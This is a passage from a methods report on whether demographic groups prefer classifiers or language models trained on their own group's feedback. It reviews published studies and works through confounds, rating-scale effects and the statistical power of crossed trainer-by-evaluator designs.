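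The table for personal attacks was the only one in which each group's own classifiers predicted its labels best, with a lead of 0.4 points for both men and women. In Lerner and colleagues' gender table, the men's classifiers predicted women's labels better than the women's own classifiers did (62.7 to 62.0), and the women's classifiers predicted men's labels better than the men's own did (60.7 to 59.8).

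When the own-group term was positive, it was often because one group's classifiers did better on both groups' labels, but by more on their own group's. In the 2020 age table, the over-30 classifiers led by 3.7 points on the labels of people over 30 and by 0.5 points on the labels of people under 30. The own-group term is half the difference between these leads, or 1.6 points.

The race table has the largest own-group term of the nine:

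| | Tested on non-White annotators' labels | Tested on White annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on non-White annotators' labels | 55.6 | 58.1 |
| Trained on White annotators' labels | 58.4 | 66.5 |
| Trained on everyone's labels | 57.4 | 64.5 |

Classifiers trained on White annotators' labels outperformed those trained on non-White annotators' labels by 8.4 points on White annotators' labels and by 2.8 points on non-White annotators' labels. Performance was better on average when the training and evaluation groups matched, but a site that wanted to follow its non-White users' judgements would still have done better with the classifiers trained on White annotators' labels. One possible reason is that the non-White annotators' labels were noisier or fewer.

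Politics produced no in-group preference. Among Democrats and Republicans alone, the own-group term was −0.1. The independents' classifiers were the worst of the three at predicting independents, scoring 62.2 points, against 63.9 for the Democrats' classifiers and 63.8 for the Republicans'.

### What the two later studies tested

Al Kuwatly and colleagues and Lerner and colleagues both concluded that annotators' backgrounds affect classifiers. This can be true even if own-group terms are small, because both studies tested the classifiers on labels from all groups together. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether two groups' classifiers had the same distribution of scores. When the judges are an even mixture of both groups, an own-group preference mostly cancels out, so the test detects differences in general quality.

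Al Kuwatly and colleagues found clear differences for first language, age and education, but none for gender (p = 0.83). Lerner and colleagues found differences for gender, race and age. These p-values treat 20 classifiers as independent observations, although they all learned from the same pool of annotators, so they are weak evidence about whether new annotators from the same groups would give the same result.

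The better trainer group also varied between studies. Labels from older annotators produced better classifiers for personal attacks, while labels from younger annotators produced better classifiers for equal treatment. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies asked different questions and split the age groups at different points, but they don't support a general rule about whose labels to prefer.

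Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that native English speakers are better than non-native speakers at recognising personal attacks. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels caught more attacks in every test set and wrongly flagged about as many harmless comments. The same pattern appeared for annotators whose education ended at high school or earlier. These groups may be more skilled, or they may label more comments as attacks, which would teach a classifier to flag comments more readily, and the F1 scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

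### How far to trust the small numbers

Lerner and colleagues give a 95% interval for each cell. If the cells are treated as independent, these intervals combine into approximate ones for the own-group terms:

| Trait | Own-group term | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.7 |
| Race | +2.8 | 1.5 to 4.1 |
| Age | +0.85 | −0.9 to 2.6 |
| Politics | −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.5 |

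Only the interval for race excludes zero, and even that interval is probably too narrow, because the 20 classifiers for each cell all learned from the same annotators.

In these studies, the same people could be both trainers and evaluators, a flaw that would tend to create a false in-group preference. Binns and colleagues and Al Kuwatly and colleagues tested their classifiers on new comments, but drew the annotators for training and testing from the same pools. In Lerner and colleagues' study, an annotator's labels could fall on both sides of a random division. Such overlap can produce a surplus on the diagonal even for arbitrary groups. Because the surpluses were small despite this, a large in-group preference in these tasks is less likely.

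Lerner and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each evaluator group, which could also hide a real preference, especially for politics. Independents' odds of saying that the average American would accept different treatment of the two comments were 0.68 times those of Democrats. If the groups differed mainly in this way, the tuning would have removed most of what an own-group term could detect.

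Another problem is that the classifiers were weak, and a classifier that has learned little from its trainers can't have learned much that is specific to them. All of the scores in Lerner and colleagues' group tables are between 55 and 67, where guessing gives 50. The new comment pairs were so contentious that classifiers trained on them alone did not clearly beat guessing, so the researchers added older data.

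The labels in this study were also guesses about the average American's opinion, which could have made the groups look more alike. The rate at which annotators' own opinions matched their guesses ranged from 73% among LGBTQ+ annotators to 90% among people over 67. For age, the difference between groups changed direction. Compared with younger annotators, those aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of accepting different treatment when they gave their own opinion, but 1.27 times the odds when they guessed the average American's. A table based on people's own opinions might therefore look quite different, at least for age.

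### Mixed classifiers did about as well

If in-group preference is small, a group should lose little by sharing a classifier. Al Kuwatly and colleagues' results are a fair test of this, because the mixed classifiers learned from as many labels per comment as the others. The mixed classifiers did better than the group's own classifiers for four of the eight evaluator groups: men, women, people under 30 and people with education beyond high school. People with no education beyond high school lost the most, with 84.7 points from the mixed classifiers against 88.5 from their own. Native English speakers lost the second most, with 78.3 against 81.4.

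Lerner and colleagues' shared classifier did better than group-specific classifiers for seven of nine groups, but it had more data because it was trained on everyone's labels. For people aged 38 or over, it scored 66.0, compared with 59.1 for their own classifiers.

Lerner and colleagues also had the groups' separate classifiers vote with equal weight, so that the largest group wouldn't dominate. The combined vote did significantly better than the shared classifier for eight of nine groups. For non-White annotators, for example, the score rose from 56.5 to 60.5. The exception was people under 38, for whom the vote scored 55.6 and the shared classifier 55.8.

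Giving groups equal weight may explain part of this improvement. But voting among several classifiers usually improves results regardless of who trained them, because their individual errors partly cancel. To measure the benefit of equal weight, the researchers would have needed to compare the vote with one among classifiers trained on randomly formed groups.

### Language models that only software judged

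The classifier studies found almost no in-group preference, but they don't settle whether people prefer chatbots trained by their own group. A chatbot's answer can vary in tone, length, advice and values, so it gives groups more to disagree about than a comment classifier's yes or no.

Ali and colleagues trained models on feedback from contrasting groups. They used one pool of 1,761 answers, all on gender-related topics, and the same number of ratings from each group in each pair of groups. Their seven base models had 1 to 14 billion parameters and were all "uncensored" versions, which lack the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. Standard chatbots might respond differently to the same training.

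Averaged over the seven, models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Liberals' feedback produced about 4.9 more emotionally aware answers per hundred than conservatives' feedback, and White participants' feedback produced about 4.6 more per hundred than Black participants' feedback.

All these scores came from GPT-4o-mini, and nobody from the six groups judged any of the finished models. For the political comparison, the table looks like this:

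| | Judged by liberals | Judged by conservatives | Scored by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on liberals' feedback | Missing | Missing | 4.9 more aware answers per hundred |
| Trained on conservatives' feedback | Missing | Missing | Reference |

The tables for gender and ethnicity have the same gaps, so the study gives no own-group term. It shows that feedback from two groups can produce measurably different models. Liberals' feedback could have made a model that everybody finds more emotionally aware, or one that just gets higher ratings for emotional awareness from GPT-4o-mini.

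Participants might not agree with GPT-4o-mini about which model is better, since their own ratings differed by political group. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving the same answers a higher rating for emotional awareness. They may be more generous raters, in which case they would rate both models higher and still agree with GPT-4o-mini about which is better. Or they may recognise emotional awareness in different kinds of answers, in which case they might prefer the model trained on their own group's feedback.

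The human check on the software was also small. Two experts rated 50 answers, too few to show whether GPT-4o-mini makes the same errors on models trained by different groups. If its error rate varied by a few points between those models, that could account for the whole difference.

In Ali and colleagues' other experiments, training on all participants' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority vote for each answer lowered it by 0.158. The way disagreeing ratings were combined therefore made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback.

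Researchers could fill some of the missing cells from the data that Ali and colleagues published, without recruiting more people. A model trained with DPO implicitly scores answers:

implicit score = log-probability of the answer under the trained model − log-probability under the frozen copy

The more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher its score. A researcher could check how often each model gives the higher score to the answer that a particular group rated higher. Doing this for liberals and conservatives would give a two-by-two table of prediction rates. The table would show whether a model had learned its own group's ranking of existing answers, but not whether people would like the new answers it writes.

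This would require keeping some ratings out of training, and few can be spared. The 138 Black participants each rated five answers, for at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Each answer had only about three raters across all groups.

### Language models that people judged for their own country

Agarwal and colleagues did use human judges, but only for the diagonal. Each evaluator read ten dilemmas and picked the answer more typical of their country's values, either from their own country's model or from the same model before that training. These are the estimated probabilities that they chose the country's own model:

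| | Judged by Indians | Judged by Brazilians | Judged by Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for India | 72% | Missing | Missing |
| Trained for Brazil | Missing | 58% | Missing |
| Trained for Japan | Missing | Missing | 71% |

The results for India and Japan were clearly above 50%, while Brazil's could be due to chance. This comparison had 31 Indian, 40 Brazilian and 33 Japanese evaluators.

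The trainers in this study were respondents to an international survey of values. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 per country to match the population by sex, age and education. These people never saw an AI model's answer. Instead, other language models turned each person's survey replies into invented dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. One dilemma was about a factory worker in Brazil deciding whether to join an unofficial strike. This produced about 18,000 training examples per country. Each row of the table therefore reflects a country's survey answers as other AI models interpreted them.

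The evaluators in each country also differed demographically from the trainers. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, including those in a second comparison, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Strictly speaking, the trainer and evaluator groups therefore match only in nationality.

Partly for this reason, Agarwal and colleagues asked what was typical of the country rather than what evaluators liked. One Japanese evaluator described a difference between the two, writing that society valued harmony and unity while they personally cared more about individual expression. The questionnaire also asked which answer better matched the evaluator's own values, but the paper reports only the judgements about the country. The percentages therefore measure how well people recognised national values, and a person could recognise those values in a model without preferring it.

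The largest gap is still the untested combinations of trainer group and evaluator group. Automated tests by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Indians, if asked, might well have found another country's model almost as typical of India as India's own model.

In those tests, another AI model scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy, each from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the averages with published scores for each country. The distance between a model and a country was the average difference across the nine dimensions:

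| Distance | Value |
|---|---|
| Between India and the model before training | 1.304 |
| Between India and the model trained for India | 0.943 |
| Between two countries, on average | 0.494 |
| Between two countries' trained models, on average | 0.089 |

Training for India brought the model 0.361 closer to India. But the trained models ended up very close to one another, 0.089 apart on average, which limits how much of this gain can be specific to India. If the Indian model is about that far from the others, replacing it with another country's model would increase the distance to India by at most about 0.089, so at least three quarters of the gain would remain.

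This is an estimate from automated scores, and human evaluators may notice things that nine averages don't capture. One evaluator, for instance, found a WhatsApp group in an answer about family reunions "quintessentially Indian". Still, much of the 72% in India could come from changes that all the trained models share, such as a move away from the original model's American outlook. To avoid a related problem when they tested further base models, Agarwal and colleagues chose Brazil over India. Brazil lies further from the average of all countries, so a model could not do well there just by moving towards that average.

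The percentages also depend on the dilemmas used, which were those that best separated each country's model from the baseline. The equivalent in a crossed study would be to pick the dilemmas on which the Indian and Brazilian models differ most, and those could be quite different.

In the second comparison, 37 Indian and 35 Brazilian evaluators compared their country's survey-based model with one trained on feedback from actual people in the same country. That feedback came from Community Alignment, a data set of preferences from about 3,500 people in five countries. Indians chose the survey-based model 62% of the time and Brazilians 52%, which was no better than chance. Since both models were meant for the same country, this compares two kinds of training data and doesn't measure in-group preference.

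Agarwal and colleagues could have run a small crossed study, because they had evaluators in two countries and a model trained on real people's feedback from each. If both groups of evaluators had compared the Indian model directly with the Brazilian one, the difference between the two groups' choice rates would have measured in-group preference. Other data sets offer fewer such opportunities. PRISM collected preferences from people in 75 countries but includes only nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, so Agarwal and colleagues could not use it to train a model for each country.

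## What an in-group preference can and cannot be taken to show

Suppose a study finds a positive own-group term, such as the 0.4 in the seven-point example, that is too large to attribute to chance. Several things could produce it. Researchers can tell most of them apart, but usually only if they planned extra measurements before the study began.

### Shared taste or loyalty

If blinding worked, the preference comes from taste that the evaluators share with the trainers.

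To measure loyalty, researchers can add a labelled arm, in which evaluators read the same answers with a line naming the group that trained the model. Half of the labels are true and half are false. Every answer then appears equally often under both labels, so differences between the texts cancel when the analyst compares the labels. Here are some invented results, averaged over both models' answers:

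| | Judged by group A | Judged by group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as A's model | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Labelled as B's model | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| No label | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The same subtraction as before gives an own-group term of 0.3 for the labels. A's members score an answer 0.6 higher when it carries their own group's name, but looking at them alone would be misleading, because if group A were doctors, everybody might trust A's label more. Averaging over both groups removes the effect of that kind of prestige.

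False labels deceive evaluators, so an ethics board will probably want the researchers to explain the deception to them afterwards. Comparing true labels with no labels avoids the deception. Loyalty then appears as a larger own-group term when the labels are visible. This comparison can't show whether a group's name would also raise the rating of an answer that doesn't sound like the group.

### Liking one's own or disliking the other

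Group A's members rated their own model 5.6 and group B's model 5.0. They may have been generous to their own model or harsh to B's, and the own-group term is the same either way.

Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2016), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, separated favouring one's own group (endophilia) from disfavouring other groups (exophobia). They studied exam grading at Maastricht University, where about half the business students were German. In June 2012 they had invigilators put yellow sheets on the desks in the first three rows of each block, asking those students to write only their ID number. The exams office had already fixed the seating, so whose name the grader would see was effectively random. The nameless exams served as a neutral baseline.

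The sample covered 1,495 exams and 42 graders. Students who shared the grader's nationality scored 0.165 standard deviations higher when their names were visible (p = 0.033), roughly the distance from the median to the 57th percentile. Students of other nationalities scored 0.028 higher with their names visible, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the graders favoured their compatriots without marking other students down.

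This conclusion depends on graders treating nameless exams neutrally. If missing names irritated them, they would have marked those exams down, and favouritism would look larger than it was. Of the 33 graders who answered a survey, four said they felt annoyed. Leaving those four out raised the estimate to 0.255, so irritation probably doesn't explain the result.

Names were also an imperfect label. When nine staff members guessed nationality from 50 of the students' names, they got about 65% of the German and Dutch names right. Favouritism by nationality was 0.255 on the less mathematical exams and roughly zero on the others. A labelled arm should therefore include open-ended prompts, since a label may have little effect when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

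In the labelled arm above, the unlabelled answers serve as the baseline, as the nameless exams did. Compared with those answers, A's members rate answers with their own group's label 0.4 higher and answers with the other group's label 0.2 lower, so they both favour their own group and mark down the other.

For blind judgements, the neutral point has to be another model, and the obvious candidates are the models in the reference rows from the design section. In the ten-point example, A's members gave their own model 8, the mixed-feedback model 7.5, B's model 7 and the base model 6. They seem to like their own model by half a point and dislike B's by half a point if the mixed-feedback model is the neutral point, but they like both if the base model is.

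The mixed model is a poor judge of this question. It learned equally from both groups, so its answers will tend to fall midway between theirs, and the comparison will show equal parts liking and disliking whatever people feel. Feld and colleagues worked out the same problem for a grader who treats a nameless exam as an average student's. If e is the true favouritism, x the true dislike and p the share of students from the grader's own group, the study would measure:

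apparent liking = (1 − p) × (e + x)

apparent disliking = p × (e + x)

The design can recover only the sum of liking for one's own group (e) and dislike of the other group (x). If a model trained on 80% group A feedback served as the neutral baseline, A's members would appear to show four times as much dislike of the other group as liking for their own. Feld and colleagues tested whether their graders judged against a mixed baseline of this kind and rejected the idea, although the evidence for nationality was borderline (p = 0.053).

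Using the base model as the neutral point can hide dislike of a group's taste, because feedback from any group may teach general skills that everybody values. A third group's model could serve instead if evaluators were indifferent to that group's taste, but a researcher would have to show that first. For blind judgements, it seems best to report both reference rows and to avoid calling the result liking or disliking.

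### Group membership or something that travels with it

Researchers can randomly assign people to be trainers or evaluators but not to be Brazilian or conservative, which limits the causal conclusions they can draw.

Every evaluator judges every group's models, so the effect of switching models is causal. In the seven-point example, training on A's feedback instead of B's raised the scores from A's members by 0.6 and lowered those from B's members by 0.2. These results show the effect of feedback from these recruits, but not whether A's members prefer what they do because they belong to group A or because, for example, they are younger or live in a city.

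In Lerner and colleagues' data, 61% of non-White annotators were 37 or younger, compared with 40% of White annotators, so an apparent racial in-group preference could partly be an age in-group preference. Party affiliation was also correlated with recruitment platform, with about 60% of Republicans coming from Mechanical Turk, compared with 41% of independents.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, showed how easily such factors can be mistaken for a group difference. Earlier papers had disagreed about whose judgements of offensive text language models match best. Alipour and colleagues compared three models with about 220,000 human annotations from five data sets. The models matched women better than men in four data sets, but the reverse was true in the fifth. The only gap with a consistent direction was that the models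 matched Black annotators less well than White ones.

They then used regression to predict whether a model and an annotator would choose the same label. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much a regression explains, was 0.015 with only the data set, gender and ethnicity as predictors. It rose to 0.213 when they added the text's difficulty, the annotator's readiness to call things offensive, the annotator's agreement with others in the same group, and the label itself.

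The results are still consistent with real group differences. The coefficient for Black annotators grew in magnitude after the adjustment, from −0.071 to −0.118. Groups can also differ clearly on average even when membership explains little about any single label, because single labels vary so much. Some of the added factors may also be part of the group difference. If people call more texts offensive because the texts insult their group, adjusting for their readiness to call texts offensive removes part of the difference the researcher wanted to find.

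One problem that Alipour and colleagues describe is that some groups happen to get harder texts. A crossed study avoids this because every trainer group rates the same answers. To address the other problems, the researcher can balance the groups on age, education, region and platform when recruiting. Where that isn't possible, a separate same-group indicator for each trait can help. To separate race from age, for example, a study would need younger and older panels of both White and non-White trainers.

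A company deciding whether to train a separate model for India can use the own-group term without knowing whether nationality, language or schooling causes the preference, but a sociologist who wants to explain the preference needs to separate these causes.

### Values or surface style

Members of group A might prefer the model their group trained because its answers reflect their views on family, or because it writes short paragraphs. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect groups to differ over substance. It analyses PRISM, a dataset in which over 1,500 participants scored how much they cared about various qualities in an AI answer. Demographic groups differed most on values, creativity, safety and diversity. But people's stated priorities don't show what they react to in a particular answer.

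Length is the easiest feature to check. If everybody likes long answers, a wordy model gets a higher main effect and the own-group term doesn't change. Length adds to the own-group term only if the models differ in length and the groups differ in how much they like it:

own-group term due to length = ½ × (difference in length) × (difference in the effect of length)

Suppose the answers from group B's model are on average 100 words longer than those from group A's model. An extra 100 words lowers an answer's rating by 0.3 points among group A's members and raises it by 0.1 among group B's. These effects differ by 0.4 points, and half of that difference accounts for 0.2 of the 0.4-point own-group term. An analyst can estimate the effects from the variation in length among each model's own answers. The regression must let the effect of length differ between evaluator groups, because a single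 length term would leave the groups' different length preferences in the own-group term.

A more direct check is to edit all the answers to the same length and format and have new evaluators judge them. If the own-group term falls from 0.4 to 0.1, most of it came from features the editing removed. Some of those features may have been substance, because shortening a long answer often removes caveats, and caveats can express values. Another check is to use prompts on which values hardly matter, such as how to descale a kettle. If the in-group preference is just as strong on those prompts, it is probably about style.

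Asking about several qualities separately also helps. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, 20.8% of the answers that participants found emotionally aware also struck them as toxic, an overlap that one overall score would have hidden.

### Unequal label quality

Noisy feedback from one group lowers the main effect of that trainer group. In studies that fill cells with predicted labels, it can also produce a false in-group preference.

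Suppose two groups have exactly the same taste. A classifier has learned what this taste implies for some share of items and guesses on the rest. The evaluators' labels follow the taste for some share of items and are random otherwise. Then:

accuracy = 50 + 50 × (share learned) × (share of labels that follow the taste)

If A's classifiers have learned 0.5 and B's 0.3, and the shares for the labels are 0.6 and 0.4, the table is:

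| | Tested on A's labels | Tested on B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's labels | 65 | 60 |
| Trained on B's labels | 59 | 56 |

The own-group term is one point, even though the groups don't differ in taste. A positive term appears whenever the group with the better classifiers also has the more predictable labels, and we expect the two to go together. In the race table from Lerner and colleagues, the row and column averages alone would produce about 1.5 of the 2.8 points this way.

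It is unclear whether the non-White annotators' labels really were noisier. Lerner and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to 0.5 and found slightly less of it among non-White annotators (0.11) than among White ones (0.17). That could be because fewer non-White annotators rated each pair, and a pair with only one label from a group shows no disagreement. The gap for age was much larger, with 0.36 among annotators under 38 and 0.12 among older ones. Every classifier in the age table did worse at predicting the younger group's labels, yet the classifiers trained on those labels performed better. Disagreement within a group is therefore only a rough guide to how well its feedback trains a model.

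Inattention has a similar effect when people rate finished models. Suppose every careful rater scores A's model 0.6 higher, but B's members click at random two thirds of the time. B's average gap shrinks to 0.2 while A's stays at 0.6, which produces an own-group term of 0.2. This could easily happen if the groups came from different platforms. In their first batch on Mechanical Turk, Lerner and colleagues could accept only 140 of 500 submissions.

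Researchers can measure carelessness by showing each person a few items twice. They can also randomly flip some of the more consistent group's labels until both groups are equally noisy, then retrain the models. If an own-group term remains, unequal noise in the training labels didn't cause it.

### The measurement scale

Even with perfect labels, an in-group preference in ratings may depend on the numbers printed on the scale. In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) pointed out that researchers measure one thing, such as the proportion of words a person recalls, to learn about another, such as memory. He argued that they can't interpret many interactions without saying how the two are related.

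Ratings stand in for satisfaction in the same way. Here is an invented table on a ten-point scale, with the square root of each score in brackets:

| | Judged by group A | Judged by group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on group A's feedback | 9 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Trained on group B's feedback | 4 (2) | 1 (1) |

The average rating is 5 within groups and 4 across groups, so the own-group term is 1. If we take the square root of each rating first, both averages are 2 and the term is 0. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the rating, the whole in-group preference comes from the rating scale. Whether it does cannot be determined from the ratings alone.

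Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if changing the scale can make it disappear. The term applies to interactions without a crossover. The interaction in the table above has no crossover, because both groups prefer A's model and A's members score both models higher than the other group does.

In this report's first example, A's members preferred their own model by 8 to 7 and B's members preferred theirs by 6 to 5. The interaction contrast is the sum of these two leads. Any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher keeps both leads positive, so their sum stays positive. This holds even if the two groups use the scale differently, because each lead compares scores from the same people. Inattention can't create this pattern either, because random clicking shrinks a preference but doesn't reverse it.

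A crossover can also occur between evaluator groups, with each model getting a higher score from its own trainer group than from the other group. This pattern holds under any rescaling applied to everyone's scores, but it isn't reliable if the groups use the scale differently.

With two groups, there is a quick way to check whether a different scale could remove the interaction. Each group ranks its own model first only if the own-group term is larger than the difference in model quality. Each model does best with its own group only if the term is larger than the difference in leniency. If the term is smaller than both differences, the interaction is removable. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives the general rule that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table is always uninterpretable. The race table has the largest in-group preference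 among the classifier studies, but a different scale could remove it because its own-group term of 2.8 is smaller than both main effects.

The argument requires a crossover that sampling error is unlikely to explain. A lead of 0.2 for B's model among B's members proves little if its standard error is 0.3. The argument also relies on cell averages, and rescaling individual ratings before averaging them can reverse a small lead when one model's scores are more spread out. It therefore helps to check how many evaluators in each group rank their own group's model first.

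When there is no crossover, researchers can collect a second kind of judgement. Birnbaum (1974) had this problem when people rated how likeable a person described by two adjectives would be. He then asked people to judge directly how much two such persons differed in likeableness. These judgements also did not fit a simple sum of the adjectives' effects, so he concluded that the interaction was real. In a crossed study, evaluators could say how much better one model's answer is than the other's. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) gives a statistical test for removable interactions.

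### When no in-group preference appears

An own-group term near zero also has several possible explanations, even in a study large enough to detect a preference. The groups may have the same taste, or they may have different tastes that training failed to pass on to the models. People may also differ so much within each group that the group has no typical taste to pass on. Finally, the scale can hide a preference, because a transformation can remove an interaction as well as create one, as *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* notes.

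Before training any models, researchers can check for shared taste by comparing how often two people agree when they come from the same group and when they come from different groups. If the rates are equal, there is no group difference for the models to learn. The result may depend on which trait defines the groups. Li and colleagues measured how often nine reward models agreed with people's choices in PRISM. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. Religion has more categories, some of them small, which widens such gaps by chance. Still, a null result for gender is weak evidence of what a study of religion would find.

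If the training was weak, the models' answers will also be close to the base model's, and each model will be poor at predicting new choices by the people who trained it. As a control, researchers can train one more model on feedback they have altered to favour, say, very short answers. If evaluators can't tell that model from the others, the training was too weak to teach a model a group's preferences either.

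Contentious items make this harder, because the items most likely to divide the groups can also be the hardest to learn. On Lerner and colleagues' contentious pairs, four classifier set-ups scored between 48% and 52%, compared with 59% to 71% on the older data.

Raters within the same group may well disagree widely about chatbot answers. In the data from Ali and colleagues, raters of the same answer gave differing scores 85.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.38 among both women and men and ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Such low values could reflect carelessness or firm personal tastes. Showing raters the same items twice distinguishes the two, because someone with firm tastes will give the same scores again.

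Together, these measurements should give different patterns for the three explanations:

| Measurement | Same taste in both groups | Training too weak | Wide disagreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a group | High | High | Low |
| Agreement between groups | As high as within | Lower than within | About as low as within |
| Same person asked twice | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
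| Model predicts its trainers' new choices | Well | Hardly better than the base model | Poorly |
| Evaluators notice the model trained on altered feedback | Yes | No | Yes |

If people disagree widely but consistently, a round robin among individuals is the natural next study, because it can detect personal preferences that don't align with group membership.

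## Raters, training runs and statistical power

An in-group preference is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes error from all four cells of the table. A study can therefore have a good chance of showing which group's models are better but little chance of showing whether each group prefers its own.

### Why interactions need larger samples

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) compares the standard errors of a main effect and an interaction in an ordinary experiment where half the participants get a treatment. The main effect is estimated by comparing one half of the N participants with the other. If individual results have a standard deviation of σ, this comparison has a standard error of 2σ/√N. Estimating whether the treatment works better for men than for women requires comparing four quarters of the sample, which doubles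 the standard error to 4σ/√N.

Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. For example, a treatment might add 25 points for one group and 15 for the other, which gives a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. Because the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, the interaction is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the researcher needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect.

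A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, but the interaction is only 0.7 standard errors away. Studies that do detect the interaction also overestimate it, because their significant estimates average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value.

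The figure of 16 depends heavily on the assumption about size, as Gelman's follow-up, *"You need 16 times the sample size," explained* (2023), makes clear. In a study of raters, the "treatment" is switching from B's model to A's. The same arithmetic gives:

| A's members prefer A's model by | B's members prefer A's model by | Difference in model quality | Interaction contrast | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
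|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | The same |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | A quarter |

The last row is the seven-point example from earlier sections. Whenever each group prefers its own model, the contrast is more than twice the difference in quality, so it is easier to detect. The rule is a problem when one model is better for everybody and the groups disagree only about how much better, as in several of the classifier studies. In the 2020 table for first language, the contrast was 1.4 points and the difference in quality was 3.9, so the factor is about 30.

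Planning is also difficult for a researcher who has already collected data from one evaluator group. Suppose a study has shown that A's members prefer A's model, and a follow-up adds B's members. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the arithmetic for such follow-ups. If the first study had 80% power and the preference disappears in the new group, a follow-up with the same number of people per cell has 51% power. If the preference only shrinks by 70%, the follow-up needs four times as many people per cell to keep 80% power. Because it also has twice as many cells, a first study of 100 people needs a follow-up of 800. But if B's members prefer their own model as strongly as A's members prefer theirs, half the original number per cell is enough.

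These calculations assume that each person gives one score. In a crossed study, every evaluator judges both groups' models, so leniency cancels. Suppose that, within a group, leniency has a variance of 0.5 and people's preference for A's models over B's has a variance of 0.25. With 200 evaluators per group judging both sets of models, differences between people add 0.0025 to the variance of the contrast. If each evaluator judged only one group's models, these differences would add 0.0225, and the study would need nine times as many evaluators to bring that back down to 0.0025.

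Even when everyone judges everything, differences in taste between evaluators and noise in single judgements contribute twice as much to the standard error of the contrast as to that of the main effect. Variation between training runs can contribute less to the contrast's standard error than to the main effect's, because a run's general quality cancels out of the contrast. In the table of eight runs from the section on mixed-effects models, the standard error was 0.17 for the contrast and 0.32 for the difference in quality.

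### The variance of the contrast

With two groups, the uncertainty of the interaction contrast has four sources:

variance of the contrast = 2a/R + 2b/E + c/P + 4s/n

Here R is the number of training runs per trainer group, E the number of evaluators per group, P the number of prompts, and n the number of judgements per cell. The letters a, b and c are the variances of the random slopes for runs, evaluators and prompts, and s is the variance of the leftover error. Each part follows from averaging:

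- Each run has a gap between its score from A's members and its score from B's members. These gaps vary between runs of the same trainer group with variance a, so the average of R gaps has variance a/R. The contrast subtracts B's average gap from A's, and the variances of the two averages add up to 2a/R.
- Each evaluator has a preference for A's models over B's, which varies within a group with variance b. The contrast subtracts the average preference of one group from that of the other, which gives 2b/E.
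- All four cells use the same prompts, so each prompt has one contrast of its own. These vary with variance c, and their average has variance c/P.
- The error in a cell's average has variance s/n, and the contrast adds or subtracts four cells, which gives 4s/n.

In a worked example, a = 0.04, b = 0.25 and s = 1 on a seven-point scale. A run's gap typically differs from its group's average by 0.2 points, and an evaluator's preference differs from their group's average by 0.5 points. The study has 200 evaluators per group, and each reads ten answers from each trainer group's models, so every cell has 2,000 judgements. If there are enough prompts to ignore c/P, the evaluators contribute 0.0025, the leftover error 0.002, and the runs 0.08/R.

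Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest contrast that the study has an 80% chance of detecting:

| Runs per trainer group | Standard error | Detectable contrast | Detectable own-group term | Detectable contrast if a is estimated from the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.41 | No valid test |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

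The multiplier of 2.8 is too low when there are few runs, because it is correct only if *a* is known. The analyst has to estimate *a* from the same few runs, which requires a stricter threshold. For designs with several kinds of random unit, Judd and colleagues set this threshold using the Satterthwaite approximation, a standard formula for the degrees of freedom. The last column uses the same approximation.

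With a single run per group, the analyst can't estimate a and may leave it out. The standard error would then appear to be 0.07, and any contrast above 0.13 would look significant. Since the true standard error is 0.29, about 65% of such studies would report a significant preference even if none existed.

### What more evaluators cannot fix

The number of evaluators doesn't appear in 2a/R, so no number of evaluators can reduce that part. Suppose the true contrast is 0.3. Using the simple calculation that treats a as known, the chance of detecting it is:

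| Runs per trainer group | With 200 evaluators per group | With unlimited evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 55% | 66% |
| 10 | 77% | 92% |
| 20 | 90% | Over 99% |

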